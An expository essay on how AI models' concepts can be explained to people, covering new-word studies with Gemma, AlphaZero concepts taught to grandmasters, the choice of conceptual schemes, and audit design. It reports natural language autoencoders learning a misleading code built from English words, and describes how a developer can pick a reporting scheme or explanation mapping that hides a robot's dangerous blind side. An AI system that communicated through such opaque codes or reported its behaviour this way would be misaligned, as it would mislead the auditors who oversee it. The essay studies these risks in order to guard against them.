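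These results are unsurprising, because the researchers started from concepts they could already describe in English. A fairer test needs a concept that is hard to describe, and the follow-up includes one: answers that a stronger model, Gemini, would assign a higher probability than Gemma's usual answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when the request included five examples instead. This is the best evidence in these studies that a new word can express a concept that is awkward to describe in English. But the study compared the word with examples rather than a description, and nobody tested whether a person could learn to recognise such answers.

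Plug-in evaluation has another weakness as a test of explanations, because it measures a description's effect on a model. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, it gave "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median for another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 to 4, even though the word had looked like a mistake. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Similarly, the description of wrong answers scored 127%, but it recommends random strings of characters and misspellings, so a person who read it would expect gibberish rather than ordinary wrong answers. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of both papers, acknowledges that nobody yet knows when a model's descriptions of its new words are reliable.

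Existing words can mislead in the same way when a system is trained to use them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one component to turn a model's internal activity into ordinary text and another to rebuild the activity from that text, scoring them on how closely the result matches the original. But *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a test in which training started from deliberately implausible guesses, such as describing a baking recipe as a text about dogs. The system rebuilt the activity almost as accurately, yet 99.3% of its statements remained implausible. Both components had learned a code made of English words, which would mislead anyone who read it as English.

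### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The strongest evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without any human games. It shares a good deal with human players all the same. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could read many human chess concepts from its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the rest:

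1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Whatever separates the two versions must have emerged late in training.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. They looked for a direction v in the network's activity such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ is the activity along the chosen line and z⁻ the activity along a worse one. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) Among the directions that fitted, they took the one with the smallest total weight, to leave out anything irrelevant.
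3. They looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not know the concept, meaning that it chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of test positions. They trained it on examples of the concept and checked whether it improved on new ones. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
4. They tried to rebuild each remaining direction from patterns in the network's activity on grandmasters' games, and then from patterns in its activity on AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error, which removed another 27.1%.

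Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts were kept. Schut and colleagues then taught 13 of these to four grandmasters. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts. They solved four puzzles per concept, saw AlphaZero's preferred lines, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

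| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the usual calculation gives at least 0.3 for that mix of rises and falls. The gain is probably real, but less certain than the published standard error would imply.

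It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Seeing AlphaZero's lines may simply have encouraged them to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it less likely with players who look for such moves all the time. A control group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would help settle this. They didn't use this control with the grandmasters, but they did with earlier versions of AlphaZero, which learned more from a concept's own examples than from random positions.

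One chess puzzle shows how hard it is to tell whether a concept is new. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough that White could later give up the queen and still stand better. Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people partly in which concepts it treats as relevant, giving less weight to the value of the pieces and more to space and activity. Some of its concepts that seem new may therefore be familiar ones that people seldom think to apply in such positions.

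The study is also weak evidence for introducing new words in particular, because the grandmasters learned from examples, without new words. Schut and colleagues chose this method to avoid having to find a common language.

### New to whom?

Both papers draw human concepts as a single circle, but different groups of people have different concepts. If we call these groups' concepts H₁, H₂ and so on, a concept can lie outside H₁ and be ordinary in H₂. "The cup on the left" has no direct equivalent in Guugu Yimithirr, but nobody would invent a word for "left" when English already has one. Only a concept outside every group's circle is new to people in general.

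In the chess study, 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games represented human knowledge. This is a reasonable sample of the best human play, but a plan could be missing from it because grandmasters avoid the plan in practice rather than because nobody understands it. Most of what the sample contains would also be new to a beginner.

Hewitt and colleagues use two foreign words to show how clumsy a language can be without the right word: the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a warm and cosy sociability, and the Korean *jeong*, an affection that develops only over time. Both are everyday words to millions of people, and an English speaker who needed one could borrow it. The position paper answers four opposing views, but none of them is that another language may already have the word.

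A borrowed word already has speakers who can explain it, correct mistakes and judge whether a model uses it properly. Plug-in evaluation could help find candidates by replacing a trained word with words from many languages and seeing which come closest. Speakers would still have to check the closest match, since the model might treat it as it treats "lack". None of these studies looked for an existing minority term before training a new word. There may be no such term for AlphaZero's plans, and a borrowed word can mean different things to different speakers, as "penguin" does.

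### Checking what the learner learned

Teaching also depends on the learner. The four grandmasters rank in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players, and Schut and colleagues chose them because they expected only the very best chess players to be able to learn AlphaZero's concepts. Even they missed more than half of the final puzzles. We can infer little from these results about whether a patient could learn a diagnostic model's concepts, or whether a technician would have time to learn a warehouse robot's.

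*Position: Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem* (Ayonrinde, 2025) argues that a good explanation must be faithful to the model, understandable to its recipient and effectively communicated. It says researchers who study the insides of networks concentrate on faithfulness and pay too little attention to the other two. Ayonrinde proposes "concept enrichment", which uses a model's representations to teach people new and useful concepts, and describes two approaches, Pre-Explanation Learning and Mechanistic Socratic Explanation.

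When a concept is new, two-way communication lets the teacher find out what the learner took it to mean. The English-speaking four-year-olds who learned "ZIV" and "KERN" had heard examples that fit either left and right or fixed directions. Adults who learn a model's concept from examples face the same ambiguity, whether or not the concept has a name. The grandmasters' final puzzles tested whether they could find AlphaZero's move. Testing whether they had learned AlphaZero's concept would also require positions where a similar but mistaken idea leads to a different move.

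## How should the scheme for an explanation be chosen?

Few readers have a chess grandmaster's patience for learning new concepts, so most explanations will have to use concepts that some people already have. A writer could use the scheme that most people use, the particular reader's scheme, the one that fits the model best, or several side by side. Each option is defensible, and the best one depends mainly on what the reader wants to do with the explanation.

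### The majority's scheme

There are good reasons to publish a safety report as one text for all readers. It may have thousands of readers, and its writers can't ask each of them which conceptual scheme they use. A common text also lets people quote the same sentences, argue about them and hold the company to them. If every reader got a different version, two people might disagree about the model only because they had read different descriptions of it. The scheme that most people share seems the obvious choice for a common text.

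But the majority scheme depends on what the writers count:

| What they count | Words for green and blue | Objects on a table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Languages | one word for both | intrinsic, the only frame common to all 13 communities in the photograph game |
| Speakers | a word for each | unknown |
| Training text | a word for each | probably relative, judging by GPT-4o's answers |

Most languages in the World Color Survey have one term for green and blue, but English, Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which have far more speakers, separate the two. The surveyed languages were also unwritten, so they contribute almost nothing to training text. Nobody has studied enough of the largest languages to say which frame most people prefer for objects on a table, and the Tamil and Spanish cases suggest that counting by language would be unreliable anyway.

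Counting speakers can also give a language a very different weight from counting text. Voronoi's *Visualizing the Most Used Languages on the Internet*, which uses older figures, gives English 1.13 billion speakers and Chinese 1.11 billion, but English accounts for 60.4% of the top ten million websites and Chinese for only 1.4%, a 43-fold difference. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) put English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026 and second-placed Spanish at 6.0%. A count of websites is only a rough guide to what models learn from, but Common Crawl, which maintains a web archive that Google, Meta and others have used to build training datasets, acknowledges that the archive has too much English.

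The majority rule is a reasonable fallback when the writers know little about individual readers, as long as they count only the people who will read the report. It doesn't help readers in the minority, though, or anyone at all if the majority's scheme describes the model badly.

### The reader's own scheme

The best argument for using the reader's scheme is that people want explanations in order to do something with them. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, turn this into a measure:

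goodness = expected payoff of the listener's decision after the explanation − expected payoff without it

In one of their examples, a house with a thatched roof burns down during a drought. Bob, who lives nearby under his own thatched roof, asks why. He considers four possibilities equally likely: thatch alone causes such fires, drought alone does, both are needed, or either is enough. In fact both are needed, so "because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" are both true, and each rules out one of the four possibilities. But Bob is deciding whether to replace his roof, which is worth doing unless drought alone causes such fires. Only the answer about thatch rules that out. If he takes the words literally, the answer about drought makes him slightly more willing to keep a roof he should replace.

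The measure can therefore be negative for a true explanation, and it depends on the listener's knowledge as well as the decision. Even an accurate explanation will have a goodness of about zero if the listener can't apply its terms.

*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, similarly recommends giving clinicians technical tools and details of how the system performs on local populations, and giving patients a plain account in their own language. Language is only part of the problem, as the Hausa-speaking technician showed, so whoever writes the account would also need to check what patients take it to mean.

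The main objection to using the reader's scheme is that it may have no short and accurate description of the model. Someone who thinks in left and right will find "it puts the cup on its right" clear, but the description will mislead them whenever the robot turns. A writer can keep the reader's terms and give a longer description, with a clause for each direction the robot might face. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harder the extra length makes the explanation to read.

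### The scheme that fits the model best

"It puts the cup on the east side" is shorter than the four-clause rule and harder to adjust when it fails. Each of the four clauses names one of four sides, so there are 4⁴ = 256 rules of that form, and an observer who saw a surprising trial could change one clause and keep the rest. There are only four rules of the form "on the east side", and one clear failure refutes any of them. Philosophers call such an explanation hard to vary. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging explanations of neural networks, ranks this among the three most important virtues, along with simplicity and fruitfulness. The compass rule also covers a robot that faces north-east, which the four clauses don't.

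There is a limit to how much a better scheme can improve an explanation. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation simpler than the model must contain some error. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the same thing. A huge network that behaves simply can therefore have a short, perfect explanation, as the robot does, but a network whose behaviour is complex by this measure can't have one in any scheme. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) describes a related trade-off, in which the AI's performance and the complexity of its environment also limit how faithful and readable an explanation can be.

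In this theory, a dictionary of fixed length converts between any two languages, so the choice of language matters little for very long descriptions. But the choice of scheme can matter for the explanations people read, because these are only a few clauses long and the dictionary can be longer.

The more serious problem is that the reader may be unable to use the scheme that fits best. Someone who has lost their bearings in a windowless warehouse can't use "east", for example. Sometimes this is easy to fix, such as by painting an arrow on the floor, but the reader may need training, as with AlphaZero's plans. Researchers can also compare only the schemes they have thought of, so one they haven't considered may fit better.

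### Putting a price on length

The trade-off between accuracy and length is easier to see with numbers. The following formula is a made-up illustration for the robot, not an established measure:

cost = (1 − fidelity) + λ × number of clauses

Here λ is the amount of error a writer would accept to save one clause. At λ = 0.05, a clause is worth five percentage points of fidelity. The writer works out the cost of every available explanation and takes the cheapest one in each scheme. These are the costs for the first robot, on the data in which it faces north 90% of the time:

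| Explanation | Error | Clauses | Cost at λ = 0.05 | Cost at λ = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the east side | 0 | 1 | **0.05** | **0.02** |
| On its right | 0.10 | 1 | **0.15** | 0.12 |
| On its right if facing north, otherwise on its left | 0.07 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| The exact four-clause rule | 0 | 4 | 0.20 | **0.08** |

A writer who compares both schemes will choose the compass rule at any value of λ. If the writer considers only the relative frame, they will choose the misleading rule, "on its right", at λ = 0.05 and the exact rule at λ = 0.02. The choice changes at a λ of about 0.033, where 0.10 + λ = 4λ.

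The data matter at least as much as λ. If the robot faces north in a share p of the trials and divides the rest equally among the other three headings, the choice changes at λ = (1 − p)/3, which is 0.25 when all four headings are equally common. At λ = 0.05, "on its right" would then score 0.80 and the exact rule still only 0.20, where lower is better. So running a few more trials with the robot facing other ways would be more useful than debating the value of λ.

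Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, prefer to set a minimum fidelity and then look for the simplest explanation that reaches it, rather than add error and length together. They can do this because researchers have access to the whole network. A minimum of 95% would rule out "on its right" here. But the same rule would pass if the robot had faced north in 96% of the trials, even though it scores 0% on the other three headings, so the minimum should apply to each heading separately.

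The formula also leaves out how well the reader understands the scheme. A third term can represent this:

cost = (1 − fidelity) + λ × number of clauses + μ × (1 − understanding)

Understanding could be the reader's score on a short test, such as pointing to the east side of several tables, and μ is the weight given to it. Suppose μ is 0.2 and a technician in the windowless warehouse scores 40% with compass terms and 100% with left and right. The compass rule's penalty is now 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.17, which is more than the 0.15 for "on its right", so the misleading rule has the lowest penalty of all. If an arrow on the floor raises the technician's score to 95%, the compass rule's penalty falls to 0.06 without any change to the explanation's wording.

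Gauderis and colleagues include a similar penalty, which grows with the gap between a network's parts and the reader's concepts. They note that researchers have worked much more on simplifying the network's description than on reducing this gap.

Treating understanding as a separate term is crude, because a reader who confuses east with west will also make wrong predictions. Where researchers can test readers directly, they should replace the fidelity and understanding terms with the share of cases that readers predict wrongly after reading the explanation. They would then only have to decide how heavily to penalize length.

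### Several schemes side by side

Pilots have long had to work in two frames of reference at once. A track-up map turns to keep the aircraft's direction of travel at the top, which makes left and right easy to judge. A north-up map stays fixed, which suits compass directions. *Dual displays* (Tlauka, Stanton and McKenna, 2000) compared each of these maps with a display that showed both. It found that, after moderate training, people with both maps did better at compass judgements than people with only the track-up map, and better at left-right judgements than people with only the north-up map.

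Both comparisons are with the map less suited to the task. They show that two maps are better than the wrong one alone, but not that they are better than the right one alone. This is still a good argument for using several schemes when the writer doesn't know what the reader will need.

A further advantage for explanations is that a reader who sees "on the east side (100% of trials); on its right (90%)" can tell that the second description is slightly inaccurate, and may ask what happened in the other 10% of trials.

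Giving more than one version of an explanation makes it longer. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes a study of 100 people in which larger explanations made readers slower and less satisfied. Readers may also look only at the version they find familiar and get nothing from the other. Designers can reduce both problems by showing one version first and connecting it clearly to the others. In *Cognitive Requirements for Aircraft Navigation*, Aretz (1990) describes the pilot's task as maintaining a link between the view ahead and the wider world, and presents a map display designed around that link. An explanation of a robot's actions could do the same by showing the robot's heading next to both versions.

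### A user, an auditor and a regulator

People also differ in what they need to know. Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, distinguish three groups by their goals:

- People affected by a system, such as someone whom a face recognition system has identified, need to know what difference other inputs would have made.
- Users, who work with the system, need to know what it is for and when it works well.
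- Engineers, who want to change the system, need to know the process inside it.

A person can move between these groups. Anyone who wants to understand the inner workings counts as an engineer here, whatever their job.

Zhou and Danks point out that someone can know that a system computes x² − y² without knowing how. It might square both numbers and subtract, or it might multiply (x + y) by (x − y). Similarly, "on the east side" and the exact four-clause rule make identical predictions for the four headings, so an affected person can use whichever is easier. For an engineer, the choice of scheme also implies something about the mechanism, since one robot might keep track of east and another might store four separate responses.

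A user making a decision, such as a technician choosing where to stand near a robot, should usually get an explanation in their own scheme. Zhou and Danks even allow the explanation to be false in places, if the errors concern only conditions that the user never meets. In a room where the robot always faces north, "on its right" is a good instruction. But only someone who knows both the exact rule and the room can tell that this simplification is safe. The instruction should also include its limits, as in "on its right, as long as it faces the loading door".

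Limits matter because explanations can make people trust an AI too much. The 2025 review describes a study of more than 1,500 people in which those who saw an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including wrong ones.

Many users also need less detail than engineers tend to offer. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, Broniatowski (2021) gives the example of a car's "check engine" light. An explanation of the light might mention irregular fuel flow, but the driver needs to know to take the car to a mechanic. Broniatowski also finds that people differ in how much detail they can use, and concludes that designers should tailor a system's output to different types of user.

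For an auditor looking for dangerous behaviour, the 10% of cases in which a short rule fails may be the most important. The auditor should therefore set λ close to zero, look at the worst conditions as well as the average, and try several schemes, including unfamiliar ones. The auditor's own scheme is a poor guide because the developers probably share it and are likely to have already found the failures that are easy to state in it. The auditor also needs the engineer's kind of explanation, since two mechanisms that agree in every test so far may behave differently in the next one.

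A regulator has to compare companies and enforce the same rule on all of them, which favours common terms with fixed definitions. The law may also limit how freely a company can translate an explanation. Broniatowski quotes the US rule that lenders must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" when they refuse credit. Suppose a lender's model scores the number of days since an applicant last moved house. A letter that cites "unstable living arrangements" would use a more familiar concept but would not name the factor the model scored.

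The applicant still has to understand the letter, so a regulator has a good reason to require both a readable notice and a precise statement that an expert can check against it. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what legal experts want from explanations under the EU's data protection law, one participant argued strongly for this kind of layering, and two wanted different types of explanation combined. That is too few people to show what lawyers generally prefer, but the proposal suits the problem well.

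### Guessing a reader's scheme from their nationality

A company that decides to use each reader's own scheme has to find out what it is, and the easiest way is to guess from the reader's country. There is some evidence that country matters. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) found significant differences between four countries in which ethical principles people most wanted AI systems to follow. But *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) cites a study in which gender, age and education were strongly associated with attitudes to AI, while national culture played a secondary role. Neither result is about the concepts people use. The evidence on frames of reference counts more strongly against guessing from country, because preferences for them differ between communities that share a language, and among the Hai||om they changed within twenty years.

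Individuals also want different things. Some participants in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) asked for more statistics and numbers, while others would rather have heard the news from a person than from an AI.

A wrong guess can do serious harm. Suppose that 70% of the readers in some country take "in front of the barrier" to mean the near side, and 30% take it to mean the far side. A company that writes for the majority will tell the other 30% the opposite of the truth, and they won't be able to detect the error from the text. Both groups would understand "between you and the barrier" the same way. If there is no neutral phrase, the company could show readers a picture and ask which object is in front. One answer won't show how someone thinks about space in general, but it may be enough for that sentence.

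*Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between knowing facts about a culture, framing them sensitively, and adapting as a conversation develops. According to the paper, most tests of AI models cover only the facts. A model could do well on such tests and still keep using "in front of" in the wrong sense after a reader's replies showed the misunderstanding.

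In *Towards a Praxis for Intercultural Ethics in Explainable AI*, Okolo (2023) proposes involving readers much earlier. Intercultural ethics concerns how people from different cultures work out together the rules for dealing with one another. Okolo applies it to explainable AI in four steps. Researchers would hold workshops, interviews and feedback sessions with the people who will use the explanations. They would study what ideas such as fairness, privacy and trust mean locally. They would account for differences in power between themselves and the community, and within the community, for example by caste, gender or age. Finally, they would test the explanations in real settings with local organisations.

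This approach can turn up schemes that designers would not have listed. For example, a workshop might show that technicians describe everything in a warehouse by its distance from the loading door. The approach also involves finding out which schemes people use and checking again later. Okolo quotes the warning that "culture is not a static variable".

So far, though, negotiation is only a proposal, and Okolo lists its effect on how well explanations work as an open question. It can settle which words to use, but not which rule the robot follows. What people say in a workshop may also differ from how they think, as it did among the BaYaka, so researchers should ask participants to predict the robot's behaviour as well as say which explanation they like.

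### Choosing the scheme that makes a model look good

A developer can also choose a scheme for the wrong reasons. Suppose a warehouse robot always brakes for people to its north, south and west, but fails to brake for 20% of the people to its east. People approach equally often from all four directions, and the robot faces each direction equally often. Here are two accurate reports of its failures:

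| Report | Failure rates | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By the robot's own sides | front 5%, right 5%, back 5%, left 5% | 5% |
| By compass direction | north 0%, east 20%, south 0%, west 0% | 20% |

If the safety limit is 10% in any direction, the robot passes in the report by its own sides and fails in the report by compass direction. A developer who published only the first report could truthfully say that the robot has no blind side, yet anyone standing to its east would face four times the reported danger. The developer need not intend to deceive anyone, since most engineers would naturally choose the robot's own sides. Compass directions are no safer in general, because they would hide a blind right side in a robot that had one.

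Explanations of a network's internals carry a similar danger. Gauderis and colleagues cite a result that researchers can map any explanation onto any network unless they assume that the network represents things linearly. A developer with enough freedom in the mapping could therefore find support for whichever explanation sounded most harmless. The remedy is to set a limit on the mapping's complexity before anyone sees the results, and then to test the explanation on new inputs and with interventions.

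For reports of behaviour, the auditor should choose the schemes before the tests begin. The developer should also hand over the raw record of each trial, including the robot's heading, so that other people can regroup the failures in ways that neither the auditor nor the developer thought of.

When an auditor searches through many schemes, some will look alarming by chance. Twenty schemes with four directions each give 80 failure rates. If the auditor flags any rate high enough to arise by chance only one time in twenty, about four of the 80 will be flagged even for a robot that is equally safe in every direction. An auditor who finds a bad direction this way should run new trials in that direction before reporting it as a fault.
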